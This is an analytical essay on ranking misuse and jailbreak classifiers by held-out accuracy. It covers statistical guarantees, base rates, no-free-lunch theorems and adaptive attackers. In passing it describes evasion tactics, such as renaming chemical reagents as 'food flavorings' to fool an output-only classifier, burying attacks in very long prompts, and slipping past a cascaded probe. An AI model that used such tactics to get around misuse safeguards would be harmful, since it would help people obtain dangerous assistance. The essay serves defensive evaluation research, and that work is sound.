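# Can held-out accuracy rank misuse and jailbreak classifiers on novel attacks?

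## What does a held-out score say about two detectors?

Companies that offer large language models to the public screen both users' prompts and the models' answers. They screen for misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training to refuse. To do this they use classifiers, or detectors, each of which takes a piece of text, or something computed from it, and labels it as an attack or as benign.

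Developers usually choose among detectors by testing them on labelled examples held out of training and ranking them by the share each classifies correctly. But attackers keep changing their methods, so a developer who deploys the top detector is betting that it will still rank first after the attacks change. Whether that is a good bet depends first on what the test measured.

### Where detectors sit

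The most obvious options are an input classifier, which scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which scores the reply as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) used one of each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a follow-up from the AI company Anthropic, describes a weakness in that arrangement. Attackers could instruct the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and the reply then looked harmless to a classifier that had no access to the prompt. The follow-up instead used an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt.

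A detector can also sit inside the model. As a language model processes text it computes, for each token (a word or a piece of one), a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) takes h from the last token of the user's message, at the model's final layer. The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages over all the tokens instead. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their better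 probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a second language model used as a classifier. Many developers run a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only on the doubtful cases.

### From scores to error rates

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. Recall (also called the true-positive rate) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

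In practice, developers tend to choose a false-alarm rate first and accept whatever recall results. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) define the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate as the score that 99% of a set of benign prompts fall below. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot.

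AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign input. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and two benign prompts score 0.5 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible attack-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, it does not give the recall at the one threshold a developer will use.

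Accuracy is the share of all inputs, attacks and benign ones together, that get the correct label. If a fraction π of the inputs are attacks, then

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Held-out accuracy is accuracy on examples kept out of training but drawn from the same sources as the training data. A developer pools labelled prompts from those sources, sets some aside at random as a test set, and trains on the rest. The developer also reserves a separate validation set for choosing the threshold and deciding between versions, so that the test set stays untouched until the end. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Another version often did much better on the test data, but a developer who had chosen it for that reason would have reported a score inflated by luck.

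### What the test guarantees

Suppose that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test items. Then a well-known guarantee applies, and it is a strong one. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, compares each test item to the flip of a biased coin that comes up "error" with the detector's true error rate. Counting errors on the test is counting heads, and the count rarely strays far from what the bias implies. For m test items, with probability at least 1 − δ,

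|true error − observed error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

This is Hoeffding's bound. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. With 2,000 test items, the right-hand side is √(3.69/4,000), or about 0.030, so the observed accuracy is within about 3 percentage points of the true accuracy. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so reducing it to 1 point takes about 18,400 items.

The bound holds for both a linear probe and a language model with billions of parameters, whatever the true error rate. Because it is so general, it gives a wider range than an exact calculation would. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 items, the bound puts the true error between 26% and 50% at 90% confidence, whereas an exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. The same bound applies to recall if m counts only the attacks, but the margin can then be very wide. The smallest of the twelve attack families (groups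 of attacks built by the same method) that Tehabsim and colleagues used has 19 prompts, which gives a margin of 31 percentage points either way.

The guarantee behind a held-out score depends on two conditions. First, the developer must settle on the detector before seeing the test items. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses the fact that a fixed detector's errors on independent draws are themselves independent draws, which is all that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Second, the test items must be independent draws from the distribution that future inputs will come from. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" in the theory.

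Even the assumption that test examples are independent can fail without being obvious. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the published prompts for one attack family all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in their final string of characters. Five hundred such prompts carry much less information about recall than five hundred different requests would, and the researchers checked their result on a further set of 850 different requests.

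### Two detectors on the same attacks

Take two hypothetical detectors, A and B, and a held-out test with 1,000 attacks.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **A catches** | 850 | 80 |
| **A misses** | 20 | 50 |

A catches 930 attacks and B catches 870. A's recall is 93%, B's is 87%, and A's lead is 6 points.

Both detectors faced the same 1,000 attacks, so whether A's lead is more than sampling noise depends on the 100 attacks where they disagreed. A caught 80 that B missed, and B caught 20 that A missed. On the other 900, either both caught the attack or both missed it, so those results don't show which detector is better. Applying Hoeffding's bound to each detector separately ignores this pairing and leaves the ranking in doubt. With 1,000 attacks the margin is 4.3 points, so A's true recall could be as low as 88.7% and B's as high as 91.3%.

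McNemar's test uses exactly these, as Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explains. If the two detectors had equal true recall, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts, less 1, squared, and divided by their sum:

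(|80 − 20| − 1)² / (80 + 20) = 59² / 100 = 34.8

If the two detectors were equally good, a test statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 34.8 would occur less than once in a hundred million tests. Noise therefore does not explain the lead, and a rough 95% interval for its true size is 4 to 8 points. If the same 100 disagreements had split 60 to 40, the statistic would have been 3.6, just below the 3.84 cutoff.

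Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used McNemar's test to compare ten publicly available detectors built on language models. At the usual 5% significance level, a couple of the 45 possible pairs would look different by chance, so Young divided the level by 45. The top detector's advantage over each of the other nine was still significant.

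McNemar's test compares two finished detectors. As Dietterich points out, it does not measure how much the result would vary with another training set or random start, so it cannot show that the method behind A is better than the method behind B. Two of the best probe designs tested by Kramár and colleagues were indistinguishable once random starts were taken into account. When the researchers resampled from their 100 starting points and picked the best probe of each design on validation data, one design beat the other 51% of the time.

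### A different order from the same attacks

Accuracy also depends on the benign inputs, which the comparison has so far left out. Suppose A has a false-alarm rate of 5% and B has a rate of 1%. Some of A's lead in recall may then reflect a looser threshold. If half of the test inputs are attacks, A's accuracy is 94% and B's is 93%. If 1% are attacks, A's accuracy is 95.0% and B's is 98.9%. The ranking reverses even though the detectors and the attacks are the same. The two detectors are equally accurate when 40% of the inputs are attacks, because A's 6-point advantage on attacks then balances its 4-point disadvantage on benign inputs.

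At an attack share of 1%, moreover, a detector that never flags anything is 99.0% accurate and beats both.

The same arithmetic changes a real ranking. Attacks made up 935 of the 1,445 prompts in Young's test, about 65%. Of the ten detectors, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3%, and a community-made version of LlamaGuard-7B had the lowest, 38.0%. The community LlamaGuard labelled 99.4% of the benign prompts correctly but caught only 4.5% of the attacks. If the attack share were 1% and every detector kept the two rates Young measured, the community LlamaGuard would rank first with 98.5% accuracy and Qwen3Guard would fall to sixth. The community LlamaGuard would still miss about 95% of attacks, so it would be hard to call it the best of the ten. An accuracy figure is close to meaningless without the attack share of the test set, and a balanced test set has a share that is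 unlikely to occur in any real service.

The low attack share also reduces the fraction of alarms that are genuine. Out of 10,000 inputs with 100 attacks among them, A flags 93 attacks and 495 benign inputs, so about one alarm in six is genuine. B flags 87 attacks and 99 benign inputs, so nearly half of its alarms are genuine. Axelsson made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and concluded that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their language-model detectors, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as the rate of missed attacks.

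### Three meanings of "novel"

An attack may be novel only in that its text is new. Suppose another 1,000 attacks are drawn from the collections that supplied the training data. Neither detector has processed these prompts, but the methods behind them are familiar. A held-out test reproduces this situation, so A would almost certainly lead again on the new sample, probably by 3 to 9 points.

More often, a "novel" attack means one from a source or family that was absent from both the training data and the held-out test. It might come from a different benchmark, or disguise the request in a way that no training example did. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports results only for this case, all from benchmarks that were not used to train the probe. Kramár and colleagues likewise made all their test sets differ from the training data. In one, attacks are buried in prompts of up to a million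 tokens, while the probes were trained mostly on short prompts. No single method was best across all their test sets.

Finally, a responsive attacker may choose attacks based on how the deployed detector behaves. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as normal for adversaries to develop new attacks that get around defences that used to work, and people found the "food flavorings" trick while trying to defeat the earlier classifiers. A test set's name doesn't always show whether it includes a responsive attacker. For Kramár and colleagues' "adaptive red teaming" set, a language model rewrote each known attack once, as part of a story. An earlier version gave the model feedback on whether its attempts had worked, but it was not significantly better and they dropped it. The final set is a fixed list of prompts in an unfamiliar style, with no responsive attacker. Tehabsim and colleagues say explicitly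 that their attacker submits published jailbreaks without optimising against the detector.

Hoeffding's bound and McNemar's test apply only to fresh samples from the known sources. Responsive attackers look for what the detector they are attacking misses, so A and B would not face a common distribution of attacks. If the new attacks come from an unfamiliar family, the 1,000 test attacks are draws from the wrong distribution, and even a million would only narrow the interval around accuracy on the known sources. A's 6-point lead could grow, vanish or reverse on the new family without contradicting any step of the calculation. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize how little can be inferred about unseen inputs without assumptions about them.

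## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove about unseen inputs?

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows that if we assume nothing about how the label of one input relates to the label of any other, every learning method does equally well on average on inputs outside the training set, including methods nobody would use in practice. This holds for a developer who has a large set of labelled prompts but makes no assumption about how their labels relate to those of other prompts. Researchers call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems, and people often cite them for more than they establish.

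### Why the known labels carry no information

The setting is a finite set of possible inputs, such as all prompts up to a million tokens long. A labelling f gives each input its true label, 1 for an attack and 0 for benign. The training data d are some of the inputs with their true labels, and a learning method is any rule that turns d into a detector h. The rule might train a neural network, or ignore d and always return the same detector.

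Off-training-set error is the share of mistakes the detector makes on inputs outside d. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives this formula as the standard example:

off-training-set error = Σ π(x) L(f(x), h(x)) / Σ π(x)

Both sums run over the inputs x that are not in d, so a method gets no credit for memorizing the inputs in d. The weight π(x) is the probability that x turns up, and L is the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the detector's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. A developer who compares detectors on a held-out test has seen the test labels too, so d should then include the test items. The sums then cover every input for which the developer has no label, including all new attacks.

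The theorem concerns the average of this error over every possible labelling, with equal weight on each. For any method and any training data that do not cover all the inputs,

average off-training-set error = 1/2

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for any number of labels k, in which the average error rate is (k − 1)/k, the same as random guessing.

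This follows because, for any unseen input x, the labellings that agree with the training data can be sorted into pairs that differ only on x. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the method returns the same detector, which gives x the same label. That label is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the error on x averages 1/2 over each pair, and therefore over all the labellings. Since this holds for every unseen input, the weighted error across unseen inputs also averages 1/2, whatever the weights are.

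The proof applies to any method because it relies only on the fact that, when all labellings have equal weight, the label of x is independent of the labels in d. The probability that x is an attack is therefore 1/2 both before and after the developer sees the data. The 2011 paper points out that, on the same assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

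### Three unseen inputs

The claim is easy to check by counting. Suppose there are three unseen inputs, and write a labelling as three digits, with 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign input. Detector A labels the inputs 110, detector B labels them 100, and detector C labels them 101. The table gives the number of mistakes each detector makes under each of the eight possible labellings.

| True labels | A's mistakes | B's mistakes | C's mistakes |
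|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 001 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 011 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each column totals 12 mistakes out of 24 predictions, which is the theorem's error rate of 1/2. A and B differ only on the second input, so A makes fewer mistakes in the four labellings where that input is an attack, and B makes fewer in the other four. A and C differ on the second and third inputs. A makes fewer mistakes in two labellings (010 and 110), C makes fewer in two (001 and 101), and they tie in the other four, where each is right about one of those two inputs.

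Every detector also has the same spread of results: no mistakes once, one mistake three times, two mistakes three times and three mistakes once. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, find the same spread when the predictor can learn from earlier outcomes. In their example, someone guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, and finds out before the next guess. There are 128 possible rules for guessing over three days, and each has this spread over the eight possible sequences of outcomes.

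The theorem depends on zero-one loss counting a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. On the uniform average, flagging an unseen input then has an expected loss of 10 × 1/2 = 5, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of 1/2, so a detector that never flags anything has the lowest expected loss. This difference in loss doesn't help anyone find attacks. On the same average, a detector that flags 60% of the unseen inputs has an expected recall and false-alarm rate of 60% each, and a detector that flags 20% has 20% for both. One detector can have higher expected recall than another only by flagging more inputs, which raises its expected false-alarm rate by the same amount.

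### A task on which each method fails

Schaffer had published a version of the result two years earlier in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), which cites Wolpert's work. He describes a trade-off in which good performance in some situations is offset by equally bad performance in others. Measured as accuracy minus 50%, detector A's performance in the table is +50 points once, about +17 three times, −17 three times and −50 once, which adds up to zero. A method that does well on the attacks its designers anticipated must do equally badly, in total, on other labellings.

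Learning theorists usually prove a different version, which involves no average over labellings in its conclusion. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, state it as follows. Take any learning method for two labels and any number m of training examples that is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution of labelled inputs for which

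- some detector makes no errors at all, and
- with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the m training examples, the method returns a detector with an error of at least 1/8.

Here the error covers all inputs from the distribution, including any that were in the training data.

The constants 1/8 and 1/7 come from the pairing argument. With 2m equally likely inputs, a sample of m examples leaves at least half of them unseen. On those, the average error over all labellings is 1/2, so the average error overall is at least 1/4, and at least one labelling must have an expected error that high. If p is the probability, under that labelling, that the error is 1/8 or more, then the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, because the error can't exceed 1 in those cases and is below 1/8 in the rest. For this bound to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*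 (Hirata, 2026) gives the proof in a form that a computer can check and obtains the same constants, with an error strictly greater than 1/8.

The error of 1/8 is small because it reflects the choice of only 2m inputs. An exercise in the textbook extends the bound to larger input sets. If there are at least k times as many possible inputs as training examples, some distribution gives the method an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). For k = 100 that is 49.5%, and possible prompts outnumber any training set by far more than a hundred to one.

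Assuming that some detector of a familiar kind is correct does not always rule out this failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if detectors of that kind can produce every possible labelling of some set of 2m inputs, where m is the number of training examples, then the bad distribution can be one on which such a detector makes no errors. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can produce every labelling of as many as 4,097 inputs, unless their activations line up in special ways. So a developer with 2,000 training examples cannot rule out the failure even by knowing that a perfect linear probe exists.

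This version proves only that each method has a bad distribution, which depends on the method. The proof gives no reason to think that this distribution resembles what an attacker would write. Two methods may well have different bad distributions, so the theorem doesn't rank them either.

### Choosing the best score or the worst

The result closest to the developer's problem concerns choosing between methods. Cross-validation splits the labelled data into parts, trains each candidate method on all parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The developer then keeps the method with the lowest error. Picking the detector with the best held-out accuracy works the same way, but with a single split. Anti-cross-validation instead keeps the method with the highest error.

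Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same list of favourite methods. One chooses the method that does best in cross-validation, and the other chooses the one that does worst, which Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation. Each scientist follows a fixed rule that takes in labelled data and returns a detector, so each counts as a learning method under the theorem. Both therefore have an off-training-set error of 1/2 on the uniform average, and neither way of choosing is better on that average.

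This is hard to believe without seeing where the worst-score rule wins. Suppose two finished detectors, A and B, disagree about exactly four inputs. A developer tests them on one of the four, chosen at random. Under the best-score rule, the developer deploys the detector that got the test input right, and under the worst-score rule, the other one. The 16 possible ways to label the four inputs fall into three groups. The accuracies in the table are averages over the four possible test inputs.

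| Inputs that A gets right | Labellings | Best-score rule: accuracy on the other three | Worst-score rule: accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 or 1 | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 33% | 67% |

In the first group, one detector is right about all four inputs, so it wins the test and is also right about the other three. In the last group, each detector is right about two inputs, so whichever wins the test is right about only one of the other three. In the middle group, one detector is right about three inputs and the other about one. If A is right about three, it has a 3/4 chance of winning the test and would then be right about two of the other three inputs. B has a 1/4 chance of winning and would then be wrong about all of the other three. Over all 16 labellings, both rules average 50% on the untested inputs.

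So the best-score rule wins by 100 points in two labellings and loses by 33 points in six. With more inputs, its losses become more numerous and much smaller. If A and B disagreed about 1,000 inputs and each was right on 500 of them, the best-score rule would use a one-item test to pick a classifier that was 49.95% accurate on the rest. This is probably why Wolpert can write both that labellings on which anti-cross-validation wins are difficult to produce and that there must be as many of them as labellings on which it loses. The count in the second statement weights each labelling by the size of the win.

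In the 2021 paper, a reply to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's book claiming to justify induction, Wolpert restates the result in terms of priors. A prior assigns a probability to each possible labelling, and the uniform average corresponds to only one prior. In his example, cross-validation chooses between two methods. The majority method gives every unseen input the label that was more common in the data, and the anti-majority method gives it the less common one. If the only possible labellings are "everything is an attack" and "everything is benign", cross-validation always picks the majority method and is always right, while anti-cross-validation is always wrong. The theorem implies that anti-cross-validation has an error below 1/2 under some other prior. Because the two methods always give opposite answers, cross-validation does worse than a coin toss under that prior.

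In one labelling with this effect, every prompt in the data is benign and every other prompt is an attack. Cross-validation picks the majority method, which then misses every attack.

Wolpert argues that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption, though he does not recommend anti-cross-validation and finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would. In the 2021 paper, he describes how scientists make the same assumption when they expect that whichever theory best predicts the outcome of one new experiment will probably be the best at predicting another. Developers who rank detectors by held-out accuracy assume the same about prompts, even when the first prompts come from known sources and the later ones from an unfamiliar attack family. The 2020 paper says this assumption has "never been formalized" and that the same unstated prior justifies contests in which entrants compete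 on a hidden test set.

### What the theorems leave open

Two detectors can still perform differently on an actual set of attacks. Any real collection of prompts has one labelling, which corresponds to one row of the first table, and in most rows one detector scores higher than the other. A tie is guaranteed only when the scores are added up across all the rows.

The theorems also don't conflict with Hoeffding's bound, which guarantees with high probability that a held-out score is close to the true accuracy on the sources it came from. The bound holds for each fixed labelling, over random draws of test items, whereas the no-free-lunch average fixes the data and varies the labelling. In the earlier example, A won 80 of 100 disagreements with B. Under most labellings of a large set of inputs, A and B are each right about close to half of their disagreements, so A would win 80 or more out of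 100 less than once in a billion tests. The uniform average gives so much weight to these labellings that it still makes such a fluke more likely than a true split strongly in A's favour, which is what a developer would naturally infer from the result.

Wolpert warns against inferring low error on unseen inputs from low observed error just because the set of inputs is vast compared with the data. In that case, error on all inputs is practically the same as error on unseen inputs, but under a uniform average over labellings, the observed error carries no information about the unseen inputs. Even if a bad detector would be unlikely to achieve a given score, concluding that a detector with that score is probably good requires an assumption about which labellings are plausible.

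Wolpert uses the uniform average as a device for comparing methods, and he calls it a "category error" to read the theorems as assuming that the average describes the world. He is just as firm that pointing out that the world is not uniform achieves nothing by itself. If one averages over all possible priors instead of all labellings, the methods tie again, so a method that beats another under some priors must lose to it by as much under the rest. A developer therefore needs a specific claim about how the labels of different inputs are related, and a reason to believe it.

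Sterkenburg and Grünwald are more critical of the uniform average, which they regard as amounting to an assumption that learning is impossible. They accept that no method can learn every task from data alone, but they deny that all methods are therefore equally justified, because many standard methods take both data and a set of candidate detectors that the user believes to be suitable. Relative to that set, learning theory shows that minimizing error on the data is better than maximizing it, and that choosing the method with the lowest cross-validation error is better than choosing the one with the highest. This seems right as a defence of ordinary practice, but it is less reassuring about new attacks, since the standard guarantees of learning theory, like Hoeffding's bound, cover only inputs from the known sources.

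Two rules with the same average accuracy over all labellings can still differ on individual labellings. In the table of 16 labellings, the best-score rule's average accuracy never falls below 33%, whereas the worst-score rule's average is 0% under two of the labellings. *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), a companion to the first paper, examines how methods differ when nothing is assumed about the labelling. By 2021 Wolpert was using the term "free lunches" for comparisons of this kind, in which one method wins rarely but by a lot and the other wins often but by a little. He doubts that they should determine which method to use, because on the usual Bayesian account a person should choose by expected error, which is the same for both methods.

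### Methods and finished detectors

The theorems compare learning methods, not the finished detectors a buyer chooses between. A buyer who knew that training a linear probe and fine-tuning a language model have the same average error still wouldn't know whether one company's probe is better than another company's language model. A method's average also includes detectors it would have produced from other training labels, which the buyer can't choose.

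A finished detector fits the theorem as a learning method that ignores its data. Detectors A, B and C in the table of three unseen inputs are methods of this kind, and any other detectors, good or bad, would tie in the same way. The buyer's rule, "take the one with the best held-out score", is a learning method in the full sense, so the result on anti-cross-validation applies to it directly. Off-training-set error covers only inputs absent from the training data, though, and in practice a buyer who doesn't have the developer's training data can't tell which test prompts those are.

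The buyer's uncertainty also differs from the kind that the theorems average over. In the theorems, the inputs are given and their labels are unknown. With misuse and jailbreaks, a person who reads a new prompt can usually tell whether it is an attack, so the labels are more or less fixed, but nobody knows which prompts will arrive. In the formula for off-training-set error, the weight π(x) represents how likely each prompt is to arrive. The theorem holds for any choice of π(x), but only after averaging over labellings. Once the labels are fixed, A's lead over B on new attacks depends on how much of the weight falls on attacks that only A catches and how much on attacks that only B catches. Attackers can shift weight between these two groups by changing which attacks they send.

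## Can an attacker always reverse the ranking?

An attacker can't always reverse the ranking. Attackers choose which attacks to send, and they can put the lower-scoring detector first only if it catches some attack that the other one misses. They could always reverse the ranking if they could also decide which prompts count as attacks. Attackers may not care about reversing it, since they gain nothing from the ranking and only need to get past the deployed detector.

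### Selective superiority

The idea that no method is best on every task comes from experiments as well as mathematics. In *Addressing the Selective Superiority Problem*, Brodley (1993) noted that in published comparisons of learning algorithms, each algorithm was best on some tasks but not all, a pattern she called selective superiority.

In *Recursive Automatic Bias Selection for Classifier Construction* (1995), Brodley treated the choice of algorithm as a practical problem. It is often unclear in advance which algorithm suits a given data set, so she wrote a program that chose among them using knowledge of each one's strengths. The program could also build a hybrid that used different algorithms for different parts of the data because, as she explained, a single way of representing the problem need not suit every input.

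Her finding concerns algorithms that are trained from scratch for each task, on tasks that nobody designed to make a particular algorithm fail. It doesn't imply that, for any two trained detectors, some set of attacks reverses their ranking. Showing that would require a separate argument about what an attacker can do.

### An opponent who invents the answers

Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* (1998) gives such an argument for search problems. An algorithm looks for the best string of n binary digits. It submits a string, receives a value, and uses the values so far to choose its next string. Culberson compares this to a film scene in which a blind man keeps twisting a Rubik's cube at random and asking a friend whether he has solved it.

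Suppose an adversary supplies the values without choosing a function in advance. The adversary picks a random value for each new string the algorithm submits, and repeats that value if the algorithm submits the string again. The answers are therefore consistent, and they define a complete function once the algorithm has submitted every string. Because the values don't depend on which strings the algorithm chooses, no algorithm can do better than another on average.

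This process is equally likely to produce any possible function, so the result is a search version of Wolpert's uniform average. The Bactra Review's *Truth from Trash* describes the adversary version as equivalent to, "if not stronger" than, the version that starts from a prior.

Culberson's proof is about search algorithms, which don't predict labels, so it has to be translated before it applies to detectors. In the translation, the detector labels an unseen prompt and the adversary then announces the true label. If the adversary tosses a coin each time, every detector has an expected error of 1/2. A hostile adversary can instead wait until detectors A and B have both labelled the prompt and, whenever they disagree, declare B right. As long as they disagree on at least one unseen prompt, B makes fewer errors than A on unseen prompts, whatever their held-out scores were. The adversary's labels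 don't contradict the training or test data, because it invents labels only for prompts outside both.

This adversary can always reverse the ranking, but only by making up labels, such as calling a request for a nerve agent recipe harmless because A flagged it. Culberson says that the proof gives the adversary "far too much power", and he considers weaker adversaries. In one of his examples, an algorithm must colour the points of a graph so that linked points have different colours, using as few colours as possible. The algorithm knows the task but can't see the graph. The adversary can still make up the graph as it goes, but its answers must all fit a single graph. Culberson also asks whether the theorem still holds if the adversary has limited time and memory, and says he doesn't know.

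A prompt's meaning constrains its label much more tightly than that, and the developer's policy settles many borderline cases. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the policy was a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. An attacker can look for requests that a detector misjudges under such a policy but cannot change the policy.

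### An attacker who chooses only the attacks

If the labels are fixed and the attacker controls only which attacks arrive, the comparison comes down to recall. For any mix of attacks,

A's recall = share both catch + share only A catches

B's recall = share both catch + share only B catches

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

A's lead = share only A catches − share only B catches

In the earlier held-out test of 1,000 attacks, A alone caught 80 and B alone caught 20, so A's lead is 8% − 2% = 6 points. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for every mix of attacks, old or new, provided both detectors face the same mix.

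So an attacker can reverse the order if and only if there is a usable attack that B catches and A misses. Sending only that attack makes A's lead −100 points. Without such an attack, the second term is zero for every mix, so the lead can't be negative. In the example, an attacker who sent just the 20 attacks that only B caught would give A a recall of 0% and B a recall of 100%, even though McNemar's test left almost no doubt about A's lead on the known sources. Sending just the 80 attacks that only A caught would instead increase A's lead to 100 points. This doesn't show how far real attacks are likely to shift in either direction.

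"Usable" here means that the attacker can find or write the attack and that it gets a worthwhile answer out of the model. The second condition rules out more attacks than one might expect, because evading a classifier can make the model's answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had got past earlier classifiers on Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, using a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other, so an attacker who evades the detector this way gets help from a much less capable model. The researchers still found the gap between 32% and 49% worrying, because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

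### When no choice of attacks puts B ahead

The exception is when detector A catches every attack that B catches. B then cannot have higher recall than A on any set of attacks.

Developers can build one detector to catch everything another catches. If two detectors use the same scores, the one with the lower threshold flags everything the other flags. A combined detector that flags an input whenever either component does also catches everything each component catches. In the example, combining A and B this way would catch 950 of the 1,000 attacks, and neither A nor B could ever have higher recall than the combination.

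The combination also raises more false alarms. If A's false-alarm rate is 5% and B's is 1%, the combination's is between 5% and 6%, depending on how often the two flag the same benign inputs. A detector that flags everything is unbeatable on recall in the same sense. If the developer raised the thresholds to bring the combination's false-alarm rate back to 1%, it would probably miss some of the attacks that only B catches, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

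Combining classifiers is a common response to selective superiority, and *Meta-classifiers and Selective Superiority* (2000) presents some evidence that it gives more robust results. But many combinations lack the guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues' production system averages two raw scores, weighting a linear probe at 55% and a separate language-model classifier at 45%. Suppose the system flags an exchange when this average is above zero. If the classifier gives an attack a score of +1 and the probe gives it −3, the average is −1.2 and the attack gets through, although the classifier alone would have flagged it. The system also runs the classifier only on exchanges that the probe scores as suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, so an attack with a low enough probe score never reaches the classifier.

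Combining the probe with the small classifier still missed fewer attacks on average than using either alone. The researchers tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had been trying to jailbreak the company's models, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Averaging the probe's and the small classifier's scores also worked better than averaging those of two language-model classifiers, probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test set itself, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

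A developer can't establish the exception from test results. Suppose B caught nothing that A missed in a test of 1,000 attacks. At 95% confidence, attacks that only B catches could still make up as much as 0.3% of attacks from the known sources, and the developer would learn nothing from the test about their share in a new family.

### Why the worst case doesn't favour the lower scorer

If attackers can reverse the ranking given by held-out scores, ranking detectors by worst-case recall instead doesn't help. Worst-case recall is the lowest recall an attacker can cause by choosing the mix of attacks, and it is zero for almost every detector. A missed 70 of the test attacks, so an attacker can reduce its recall to zero by sending only one of those. B missed 130, so the same tactic works against it.

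If a detector misses at least one usable attack, its worst-case recall is zero, whether it misses one attack in ten or one in a million. So A and B tie in the worst case, much as they do under the uniform average over labellings, and the tie gives no reason to prefer the one with the lower score. Separating them requires considering how hard it is for an attacker to find an attack that each one misses.

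### Attackers who respond to the detector

The identity for A's lead assumes that both detectors face the same attacks, but responsive attackers adapt to whichever detector the developer deploys. We then need to compare A's recall on the attacks it would face if deployed with B's recall on the attacks B would face if deployed, and the disagreement sets can't show which is higher.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the analyst's actions don't affect the process that generates the data. This assumption fails in spam filtering and fraud detection, where a classifier can get worse soon after deployment as adversaries learn to defeat it. The paper models the problem as a game and computes the classifier that would do best against an adversary playing its own best strategy. In tests on spam, this classifier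 could greatly outperform one trained in the usual way.

That model assumes that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, which Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), considered unrealistic. Their attacker has to learn about the classifier first, and also pays for each change to the message it would ideally send. In the simplest version,

cost of message x = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

where x* is the ideal message, xᵢ is the value of its i-th feature after the change, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Lowd and Meek found efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about a linear classifier to evade it. A linear probe is also a linear classifier, but its inputs are activations, which an attacker can influence only through the text of the prompt, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

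*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) gives costs a similar role in a game where a jury publishes its rule and a contestant then changes, at a cost, what the jury will judge. In all this work, a good classifier does well after the other side has responded, and it need not be the one that did best on the original data.

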